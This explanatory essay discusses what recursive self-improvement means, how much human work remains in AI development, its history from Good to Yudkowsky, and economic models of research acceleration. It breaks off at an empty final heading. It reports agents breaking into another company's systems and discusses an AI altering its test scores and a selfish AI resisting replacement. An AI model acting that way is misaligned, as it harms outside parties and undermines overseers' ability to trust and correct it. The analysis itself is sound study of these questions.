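# What recursive self-improvement means: must people leave AI development completely, or only in part?

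## The work of building an AI system, and where people take part

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer than itself. For decades after that, people directed every step of AI development. AI companies now give a growing share of the work to their existing models, and people disagree about whether this amounts to RSI. Some think it does, because AI already helps to make AI. Others reserve the term for a process with no human researchers, and under the strictest definition, chip factories and data centres would also have to run without people.

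The disagreement matters because many expect RSI to lead to an intelligence explosion or a takeoff. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI capability, driven by AI improving AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its progress becomes much faster. Authors differ on when it starts and ends.

People take part in AI development in four ways, which are often conflated in arguments about RSI. They do tasks, such as writing code. They direct tasks, by deciding which are worth doing and what counts as success. They approve work, by reviewing the result and deciding whether it goes forward. And they supply physical labour, such as installing new chips in racks. A person can give up any one of these roles and keep the others, so "leaving the loop" means something different at each stage of the work.

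### From a research question to a finished model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the people who build frontier models into research scientists and research engineers. Scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and gather data. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, has a more detailed list of tasks, grouped into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

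The cycle begins when somebody decides what to try. A company might look to improve its model with cleaner training data or a new way of rewarding correct answers. It cannot pursue every idea, because the same limited data centres also have to serve paying customers (*Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times, 2026). Choosing well takes what researchers call research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. This judgement tends to come with seniority. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how a new employee gets a broken export button to fix, a more experienced one gets a slow network to investigate, and the most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter.

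People stop taking part in this stage only when an AI system chooses the problem. If the system drafts ten proposals and a person chooses among them, that person is still directing the work, though someone who always takes the top proposal is barely directing it.

The next step is an experiment, usually on a model much smaller than the one the company hopes to build. A researcher makes a change, trains the small model with and without it, and compares the two. This is the stage where AI can most easily do the work while people direct it. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, gave an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself for long stretches) the job of making a small chatbot train faster. The agent chose better starting values for the training run and made other modest fixes that Karpathy had missed. Karpathy had chosen the goal, but he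 told the Economist's reporter that he had not touched anything. Anthropic describes a more ambitious case, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the rubric for scoring the answers, and the agents designed every experiment.

Approval at this stage mostly means code review, in which an engineer reads a proposed change before it enters the shared codebase. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer and reports that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. An engineer may therefore stop writing code and still have more work than before. For people to leave completely, code that nobody requested or read would have to enter the system that trains the next model.

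When an idea passes its small tests, the company builds it into the main training run. Data teams collect or generate the material the model will learn from. Engineers choose the settings, start the run and watch it, since hardware fails and the learning process can go wrong halfway. Epoch AI lists catching such problems and getting the run working again as separate tasks. Agents can take over much of this work. Anthropic describes how a routine upgrade began to crash training jobs, and how Claude, with access to the machines and very little instruction, traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting. Other tasks look harder to automate, and the Economist article cites negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

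Somebody must also approve the spending. A June 2026 explainer in Business Standard argues that no organisation will hand a training budget of billions of dollars to an AI system. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what owners will permit, and it could hold even if the AI would spend the money wisely. A company whose AI could build its successor unaided might still keep a person in charge of the budget. People with this power can also use it to stop work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

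Evaluation happens during and after training. People write the tests, run them, and decide whether a good score reflects a better model or a flaw in the test. Models already do some of the marking. Toner and colleagues describe developers using them at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. How much of the marking models can do depends on the subject. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has pointed out that proposed answers can be clearly checked in games, mathematics and code, but not in most real situations. People no longer take part in evaluation when AI systems write the tests, mark them and decide what the marks mean. This is arguably the stage where removing people matters most for safety, because nobody would be there to notice a flaw that the model shares with the AI systems judging it.

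Then the company decides whether to deploy the model. At this stage people give approval but do hardly any other work. OpenAI states that its people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public, so public release is not really part of the loop. A committee that approves every public release therefore has no control over a model that is already helping to build its successor. The approval that keeps a person in the loop comes earlier, when someone decides to use the new model in the company's own research.

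Some human tasks would disappear. Epoch AI suggests that AIs doing research may never need to write the memos human teams rely on, if they can share their findings in other ways. A list of everything people now do at a company is therefore an imperfect guide to what AI would have to do without them.

### Chips, power and upkeep

"AI research" here means the research and engineering that produces better models, from choosing directions to evaluating the results. "AI production" means supplying the physical things this work needs, including chips, the factories that make them, power, and data centres and their upkeep. Workers build the plants and lay the cables, and technicians replace failed chips.

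The line between research and production is not clear. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes keeping a large cluster of machines working. Much of this is software work, such as moving a job away from a faulty machine, but a person or a robot has to replace the faulty part. Chip design is also desk work. Business Standard describes a startup, Ricursive Intelligence, that wants AI to design the chips on which better AI will train. Even if it succeeds, people could still be making all of those chips. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better hardware as AI research and development wherever it improves AI, but they list buying and managing hardware among an organisation's surrounding functions. Two people could therefore agree that AI had "fully automated AI R&D" but disagree about whether people would still be making the hardware.

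The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek distinguish more clearly between machines that fully automate production, which can replicate themselves, and machines that automate research and development, which can improve themselves. Cunningham (2026) includes their passage in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of how authors since 1965 have used such terms. People would need robots to replace them in production, and a better model does not supply those by itself. Production can also hold back a laboratory that has no human researchers left. Anthropic says chip fabrication and the expansion of the power grid might set the pace of progress.

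### Five definitions

AI companies do not agree on which of these exits RSI requires. In September 2026, Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press reported that some leading companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models as RSI, while others require AI to do the work fully autonomously (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, published in the Los Angeles Times). The outside experts they spoke to differed in the same way. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of RSI has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the autonomous kind, in which an AI designs its next version, which designs the one after. These accounts use different definitions of RSI but do not conflict on the facts, so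 Thickstun and Aguirre could agree about everything happening in a laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI had begun.

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) also varies in writing by and about a single company, Anthropic. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to Anthropic's observation that AI was helping to speed up AI research. A month later, Anthropic reserved it for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Jack Clark, a co-author of that account, later distinguished this "maximalist" RSI from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity rises at a compounding rate. In September, the Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described RSI as improvement with "little to no help from humans", which covers both a company with a few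 researchers and a company with none. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the word "self" refers to.

Five labels cover most of the positions people take.

- The feedback definition: RSI is under way once AI measurably helps to build the next AI, however much people still do.
- The majority definition: RSI is under way once AI does, or is credited with, more than half of AI research.
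- The no-human-research definition: RSI requires AI to do all AI research, though people may still do physical work.
- The no-human-labour definition: RSI requires AI and machines to do AI production as well as AI research.
- The speed definition: the threshold is a set multiple of an earlier rate of AI progress, whoever does the work.

Real statements fit these definitions only loosely. Thickstun's remark fits the feedback definition. Clark's "prosaic" version is closer to the speed definition but doesn't specify a multiple. Anthropic's wording from June fits the no-human-research definition, but it describes what a system could do, and a company might never let the system do it. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, comes close to the no-human-labour definition. He told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system cannot recursively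 self-improve unless it can also enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world, but he did not say whether people could still do some of the physical work, such as carrying the chips.

### One company under each definition

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains frontier models. AI writes nearly all of its code and runs most of its experiments. Three people choose the research directions. Technicians in the data centre replace failed chips.

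Larkfield is well into RSI by the feedback definition. It probably is by the majority definition too, though this depends on how the research is measured. AI does far more than half of the research when measured by tasks or hours. But somebody could argue that a few good choices of direction contributed more to the progress than all the code, and there is no obvious way to settle that argument. Larkfield fails the no-human-research definition only because of the three people, and it fails the no-human-labour definition because of both them and the technicians.

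The speed definition cannot be applied to Larkfield until somebody measures how fast its models are improving and picks an earlier period for comparison. Progress could be slow even if AI does almost all the work there, because its three people cannot read results as quickly as they come in or because chips are scarce. Larkfield could also be in the middle of an intelligence explosion while its three people are still working there. Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an explosion could start well before AI research is fully automatic, since AI would already be helping researchers a great deal.

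If the three then resign and AI chooses the directions, Larkfield meets the no-human-research definition from that day, even though the technicians still come to work. If robots instead replaced the technicians and the three stayed, Larkfield would still meet neither of the two strict definitions.

In a harder case, the three people stay, but AI now proposes the research directions and pursues them. The three read a summary every Friday and can stop anything they dislike, so they no longer do or direct the research, but they still approve it. Anthropic expects human effort to move towards oversight, validation and verification under full RSI, so its picture has room for such people. On that reading, Larkfield has met the no-human-research definition. A stricter reader would reply that deciding which results to trust is research, and that a veto changes what the company builds. Which reading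 fits seems to depend largely on how often the three use their veto. They are steering the company if they turn down half of what they read, but if they have never turned down anything, Larkfield would probably build the same models without them. Ajeya Cotra's 2026 thresholds address this directly, because they are based on what would happen to output if the people left.

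## 1965 to 2019: from a machine that redesigns itself to automated research

The earliest writers on self-improving machines described what a machine could do but said little about who would still be working alongside it. Good imagined a machine that builds a better machine, while some later writers imagined a program that edits itself.

### Machines that design better machines

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be a better designer than the people who built it. It should therefore be able to design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine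 would be the last invention that people "need ever make".

If Good is right that people will not "need" to make any more inventions, human designers become unnecessary, but a company could still keep them on out of caution or because the law required it. Good also compares the machine with only one person at a time. A machine could beat every individual designer and still get less done than a thousand designers working together, particularly if it were expensive to run, and its owners would then want both the machine and the designers.

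Good sometimes predicted that people would leave AI development completely. In the summary of the 1965 paper, he wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines, which fits the no-human-research definition. He had gone further in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, where he predicted that once a good enough machine existed, people would hand over every problem of science and technology, and it would "no longer be necessary for people to work". That seems to include factory work. But in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good kept people in charge. They educate the machine, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Human scientists "might have to take a back seat", but the robots take orders from people, and the United Nations controls the whole thing.

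The 1959 lecture also suggests why Good never asked how much human work could remain. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many. This part of his forecast was wrong, because AI models became useful to their makers long before they could replace them. The argument over definitions is about the period in between.

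In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician Vernor Vinge accepted Good's argument but added a route in which people stay involved throughout. He called it intelligence amplification, in which better networks and interfaces would make people and computers smarter together. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he suspected that the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might bring about superhuman intelligence first.

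On this route, the system that improves is a team that includes people. If the team designs better tools for itself and then uses them to design still better ones, progress could become extremely fast with every person still at work. The no-human-research definition would count none of this as RSI. Vinge did not say how long the people would remain useful to the team. He expected ordinary automation to leave the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, and the three people at Larkfield are roughly in that position.

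### Rewriting the algorithm that does the thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who popularised the term RSI, gave it a narrower meaning in a series of posts in 2008. He wrote that people use their brains to build up knowledge and scientific methods, which help them learn more, but nobody has rewritten the brain itself. An AI that understood its own program could rewrite that program. If it wrote a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it would have a better memory when it started on the next improvement. Yudkowsky compared this to "rewriting your own source code in RAM", which means changing a program while it runs.

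Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff because of how such gains compound. Suppose the first rewrite makes a system 10 per cent more capable. If each later rewrite yields half the percentage gain of the one before, the system stalls at a little over 20 per cent above its starting point. If each yields double the previous gain, the system is more than eight times as capable after five rewrites. Growth is steady only if returns stay between these two cases, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. A later summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the two likely outcomes as a flat line or "FOOM", his word for an explosion in capability.

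Readers objected at the time that this ignored anything that might slow the process down. Yudkowsky replied that the obstacles to human growth, such as bureaucracy, come from people's own limits and conflicting incentives, and that an AI would not face them. This is a fair answer about bureaucracy, but a weaker one about an experiment that takes a month to run or a chip that takes a year to make. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the loop was so new, since earlier kinds of growth had also made further kinds possible. His exchange with Yudkowsky later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

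Yudkowsky did not say in his account that people must be absent. He accepted that an AI with little insight into its own code would depend on human programmers to improve it. People presumably leave the process later only because they can't keep up with the AI.

Yudkowsky rejected the feedback definition, or something very close to it. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from December 2008, he took up the claim that progress in chips was "already recursive" because chip engineers use computers. He asked how much the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they couldn't copy the designs. He admitted that he did not know the answers.

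The second question is the better one. Engineers would also slow down without electricity, but that does not make chip design recursive. An explosion depends on whether a better product makes the next improvement come faster, and by how much. Thickstun's remark that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next shows that a feedback loop exists, but not that it is strong. Engineers remain at work in both experiments, so this test measures only the strength of the feedback, not whether people have left the process.

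### When the system does most of the work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to asking how much of the work people still do. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a "crossover", the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. Under this majority test, people can still contribute after the crossover, as long as they contribute less than the system does.

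Bostrom's model of the process is short:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. O can be split into P, the work of people and everything else outside the system, and S, the work of the system itself. The crossover is where S overtakes P.

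If R stays the same, progress at that moment is twice as fast as the outside effort would produce alone, which is a real change but hardly an explosion. The larger effect comes afterwards, because S grows with I while P may not. When the system supplies nine tenths of the effort, progress is ten times as fast as it would be without the system. These figures assume that the two kinds of effort add up, and they overstate the speed if the system has to wait for a person at some step.

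How soon the crossover leads to superintelligence depends on recalcitrance, R. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, summarises Bostrom's case for a quick transition. He argues that human-level AI will reach the crossover within minutes to years, and that its optimisation power will then grow ever faster while recalcitrance does not rise much. One complaint in the group's discussion is that Bostrom doesn't quantify where the crossover lies. The discussion also notes that the crossover could be hard to reach, because a system gets useful inputs from the whole world, including hardware and other people's ideas, and would have to rival all of them to drive most of its own improvement.

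This matters for anyone who wants to define RSI by the crossover. Larkfield's AI does most of the research inside Larkfield, but its share might be well under half once chip designers, factory workers and rival laboratories that publish their methods also count. The majority definition counts only AI research, so it is easier to meet than Bostrom's crossover on this wide reading.

### A field that automates itself

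In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, abandoned the idea of a single machine that improves itself. He thought the shortest path to an intelligence explosion was to automate the ordinary work of AI research and development one task at a time. He argued that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks incrementally, including those people still do in AI research, and that automating each of those research tasks makes the next advance come sooner.

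The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends almost entirely on the first, which Drexler assumed for the sake of argument. He also described the recursion as "asymptotic", meaning that it approaches completeness without reaching it at any particular moment. On this view, a laboratory could get closer to full automation every year and never meet the no-human-research definition.

Drexler saw no reason for a system to modify itself. One set of programs can develop, test and release another, and each release can stay fixed while people study it. Automated research might produce a self-transforming agent but would not need one. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he called the single self-improving entity a "legacy view" and wrote that AI already improves recursively, through thousands of tools. One of his examples is automatic differentiation. Researchers once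 worked out by hand the formulas for adjusting a neural network, and had to start again for every new family of models. Once software took this over, far more people could build such networks.

This example is weak by Yudkowsky's standard, since software that does calculus is no more an AI than the chip engineers' computers were. But it shows how the human share of the work can fall without people leaving. Researchers stopped deriving formulas and spent the time on designs that nobody would have attempted by hand. Drexler also says that automation makes new tasks possible. Every task people do today could therefore be automated while people were busy with new ones.

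Drexler expected people to keep directing the work. At least for some time, they would still devise new architectures and decide what automated searches should look for. He thought AI products would need a lot of human guidance, because people have to say what they want from them, but that basic research could be fast and safe with fairly little guidance. He was partly describing how AI development works and partly advising on how to keep it safe, and the role he gave people in directing it is at least as much advice as description. A company that ignored the advice could automate the inner loop of research completely and still fit his description of recursive improvement.

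### Two questions in one term

These texts mix the question of what the "self" is with the question of how much people still do. The "self" can be a single running program, a line of successive models, a person with a computer, or a whole field. Answering the first question does very little to answer the second.

A program that edits its own algorithm every night is self-rewriting in Yudkowsky's sense, even if an engineer reads and approves each edit in the morning. If Larkfield's three researchers resigned and its AI agents trained a new model from scratch, people would no longer be doing any of the research, but no program would have rewritten itself. Two people could both say that RSI has begun, one meaning the first case and the other meaning the second.

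Good had noticed in 1962 that the first question was hard to pin down. If machines communicated closely enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### Has the term lost its meaning?

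Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that people now apply "RSI" to any automation of AI research. He reserves it for Yudkowsky's self-rewriting program and gives two reasons why the difference matters. First, current models have no special insight into how they work. Their abilities are stored in billions of numbers set by training, which an AI researcher understands no better than a human one does. A model might realise that its working memory was too small and not know how to enlarge it. Second, the feedback is slower, because automated researchers curate data, tune settings and build training tasks, often for another model, and then have to wait for the result.

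This is half right as history. The term did have the narrow sense in 2008, and technical writers kept to something like it. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) treated RSI as a property of software. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) required a self-improving AI to have a model of itself and to be able to read, understand and rewrite its own code. But the idea is older than the term, and Good's version was about designing the next machine. Automated research is arguably closer to Good's version than self-rewriting is. Even Turchin included improvement with a human in the loop, and self-improving organisations, among his types of self-improvement.

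Yudkowsky himself lent support to the point about self-knowledge in 2008, when a reader asked whether people who edited the genes that build their brains would count as the same kind of recursion. He answered that the returns would be slow because nobody understands how genes shape brains, brains are a mess to begin with, and each round would take 18 years. The first two obstacles apply quite well to today's neural networks, but the third doesn't, since a new model takes months at most to train and a small experiment can take minutes. Ignorance also slows progress without stopping it. Human researchers have never understood their models from the inside, yet they have improved them a great deal by trial and error.

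Lermen's contrast in feedback speed is weaker, because a self-rewriting program also has to test its rewrites. Turchin gives the example of a chess program whose author hopes that a new version is 1 per cent better. Confirming this takes more than 10,000 games against the old version, or about a day on a home computer. Even if the two versions were equally good, the new one would win 5,050 or more of 10,000 points by luck about one time in six, so a careful author would play many more games. General intelligence is much harder to score than chess, so a program that could rewrite itself in a second might still need weeks to test whether the change was an improvement.

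Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and expects people to eventually lose control by either route. So the complaint is about how fast things would go and how they might go wrong, and it includes no rule for how much human work can remain.

A 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong used different labels for nearly the same contrast. In "easy RSI", AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, as when GPT-5 trains GPT-6. In "hard RSI", an AI changes its own structure while keeping all its memories and goals, as if GPT-5 replaced parts of its network with a more efficient kind. One reply was that the two lie on a continuum. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already writes most of the code that goes into improving Claude Code, and the open question is how far people have to be removed from the process.

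That reply is correct about people, but the labels "easy" and "hard" distinguish an AI that builds a successor from one that improves itself. Even easy RSI, as defined there, involves no human researchers, so partial automation is neither kind. The distinction between successor and self is also a matter of degree. As the same discussion pointed out, an AI could gain new parameters that do nothing at first, leaving it identical to the old version, and then change as training adjusts them. Whether the result is the same AI or its successor again seems to be a matter of definition, as it was for Good.

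### Would a self-rewriting AI keep its goals?

The LessWrong post also claimed that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment, meaning goals that differ from what people intended, because the AI creates no successor whose goals could differ from its own. This is true only because the post defines hard RSI as self-modification that preserves every goal, so an attempt that damaged the goals would not count. The practical question is whether an AI that attempted it would keep its goals intact. Turchin lists the goal system among the things a self-improving AI might change, and editing code while it runs among the risks. An AI might also keep two versions of itself so that one could check the other, and it would then have a successor whose goals could differ.

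Perfect preservation would not make the AI safe either, because an AI that started with the wrong goals would keep them. Goals that did no harm in a weak system can also become dangerous in a stronger one. For example, an AI whose goal is a high test score may at first be able to get one only by doing the work. After a few improvements it may be able to alter the scores, and the same goal will give it a reason to. Lermen claims more cautiously that an AI might find its preferences easier to preserve if it understands how they are stored. That would protect the AI's goals from drift, but people would benefit only if those goals were good.

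The post's argument about easy RSI is stronger. An AI that trains a separate successor has its own alignment problem, since the successor might not share its goals. If the AI cares about its own survival, it may therefore have a reason to help people slow down and solve that problem first. Good described the same kind of selfish machine 64 years earlier. Real models may not have such an interest, and a company would be unwise to rely on it.

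### The judgement that people supply

In his November 2026 essay, Salvaggio connects the two questions that the older texts mixed. He borrows a technical paper's idea that every improvement loop is "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". A program that improves at mathematics by checking its answers has replaced a human marker with an automatic one, but only for that task. So the boundary of the "self" depends on which judgements the system can make without people, and it may be wider in coding than in choosing what to study.

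He doubts that the boundary is very wide yet. In a summer 2026 experiment, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach had failed. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

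The experiment is good evidence about the models of that summer, and he anticipates the objection that later models may do better. The loudspeaker comparison is less convincing. A microphone that picks up only its own loudspeaker receives nothing new, but an agent that trains a model and tests it on unseen data gets new information. The loop degrades if the agents measure the wrong thing and cannot tell, and a large part of the three people's job at Larkfield is to notice when that happens.

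## 2017 to 2025: how much research speeds up when part of it stays human

Suppose Larkfield's three people still do a tenth of its research. How much this slows the company depends on how fast the AI does the other nine tenths, and on whether more work by AI can make up for a shortage of work by people. If it can, the human work hardly limits the pace of research, but if it can't, it may limit the pace more than everything else the company does.

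### The work that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. For example, suppose a research project needs 100 days of human work, one step after another. If AI takes over 90 of those days (f = 0.9) and works ten times as fast (s = 10), its part takes 9 days and the human part still takes 10. The project then takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. If the AI were infinitely fast, the 10 human days would remain and the speed-up would be 10. With f = 0.99, the limit is 100.

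The work left to people limits the speedup more as the AI gets faster. If the AI is ten times as fast as people, a project that automates 99 of every 100 days of work runs about 9.2 times as fast as before, and a fully automated one runs 10 times as fast. If the AI is a thousand times as fast, the partly automated project runs about 91 times as fast as before, and the fully automated one 1,000 times.

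Amdahl's law assumes that everybody stays on the tasks they already had, but a laboratory would presumably reassign them. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks and combines their outputs with a harmonic mean, the kind of average behind Amdahl's law, in which the weakest tasks count most. The laboratory can move its budget between tasks, and machines take a third of that budget at the start. If machines became infinitely good at only the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. The limit would rise to 4 times if they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, and to 225 times if they took over nine tenths.

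The last figure is so large because it multiplies two gains. The remaining human tasks originally used a tenth of two thirds of the budget, or one fifteenth, so Amdahl's law alone would cap the speed-up at 15. But the laboratory can now spend its whole budget on those tasks, which makes them another 15 times as fast, for a total of 15 × 15 = 225. This seems too generous for AI research, because it assumes that fifteen times the money buys fifteen times the judgement. A company with three people who are good at choosing research directions may not be able to find 42 more.

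Jones also works out a case with no people. Machines start with half of the research tasks and then take over the rest, but they are no better on average at the new tasks than at the old ones. Research speeds up by only 2.25 times, so automating every task with ordinary machines speeds it up far less than automating 90 per cent of them with superb ones.

Some evidence supports the harmonic mean. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found bottlenecks of about this strength in the median field, though it compared different people rather than different machines. He also points out that a computer needs only a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. He accepts that fields made up almost entirely of thinking, such as software design, could speed up enormously. AI research is hard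 to classify because it is mostly software but also needs experiments.

### When AI can make up for missing people

Amdahl's law gives a single jump in speed and leaves out the feedback from better AI into research. To include this feedback, let A be the level of AI software. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count A as doubling when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. AI labour is therefore proportional to A. Human labour, H, and computing power stay fixed.

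Now suppose that AI and people can substitute for each other in the way economists call Cobb-Douglas. Leaving out constants, total research effort, E, is

E = A^a × H^(1 − a)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and means that 1 per cent more AI labour adds a per cent to research effort. Effort produces better software according to a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

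On the left is the rate at which software improves. The symbol β stands for how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. The symbol λ stands for how much faster progress goes when more effort goes in at the same time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Putting the first formula into the second shows that the growth rate of A varies as A^(aλ − β). If aλ is greater than β, each doubling of the software takes less time than the one before. Dividing by β gives the condition for acceleration:

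a × r > 1, where r = λ/β

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research input to date doubles. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain that when AI does all the research, so that a is 1, and doubling the input more than doubles the output, the next doubling can draw on more than twice as much and so comes sooner. When people still do part of the research, r has to be higher for doublings to keep coming sooner.

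Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They lowered these figures to allow for a fixed supply of compute, by multiplying λ by the weight of labour relative to compute, so r can be used in the condition as it is. If r is 1.2, progress accelerates once a exceeds about 0.83. If r is 3.6, the threshold is about 0.28. If r is 0.4, the threshold is 2.5, which a cannot reach, so progress would slow down even with no people left in the research.

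The table gives the results for some illustrative values of a. The third column uses Davidson and Houlden's assumption that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with its logarithm uniformly distributed. The last column covers the opposite case, in which every task is indispensable and a is the share of the work that AI does.

| a | r needed for acceleration, if AI can make up for people | Chance that r is that high | Cap on research effort, if every task is indispensable |
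|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 45% | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 54% | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 58% | 100 times |
| 1 | 1 | 58% | none |

If AI can substitute for people, removing the last of them adds little to the chance of acceleration. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 doubles that chance, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only four percentage points.

Crossing the threshold also changes the pace only slightly. Davidson and Houlden's middle values are 0.3 for λ, after the reduction for compute, and 0.25 for β. With these values, each doubling of the software takes about 3 per cent longer than the last when a is 0.7, and about 3 per cent less time when a is 1. A laboratory could therefore go from slowing down to speeding up and not notice for a long time.

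The weight a also differs from the share of code or tasks that AI produces. A million lines of easy code may add less to progress than one good choice of experiment. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the share it spends on each input should match that input's weight, so its accounts would be a better guide to a. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but they found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for their own research. The majority definition of RSI therefore has no special connection with acceleration. Even when measured by weight, a bare majority is too little if r is 1.2, and a minority can be enough if r is 3.6.

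### How far to trust the estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden reach their estimate of r = 1.2 by adjusting an earlier figure five times. They start from an estimate that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They double this figure because efficient training also yields more capable models, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Every adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the estimate is very weak evidence that r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden say much the same about their numbers and call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

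Direct estimates of r have similar problems. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each field, which misses useful work from neighbouring fields. Compute also grew quickly throughout the period, and some of the gains that they credit to better software may have needed the extra compute. If so, r would be lower once compute stopped growing.

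Even an exact value of r would not determine how fast research speeds up, because r is only the ratio of λ to β. Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.4. If AI replaced every researcher and there were no other bottlenecks, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last, and the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden's r is only slightly lower, but in their model each doubling initially takes 97 per cent as long as the last. The difference comes mostly from λ, since a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This fits badly with the duplicated effort that Chan and colleagues list among the obstacles, so the tenfold rise would probably take longer than they estimate.

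In Davidson and Houlden's model, most of the speed comes from the initial jump when automated researchers start work. They estimate that this jump multiplies the pace of software progress by 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They see about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. These estimates apply only if people stop approving work as well as doing it, because the scenario has no pauses to understand new developments, check their safety or assess legal risk.

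### When every task is indispensable

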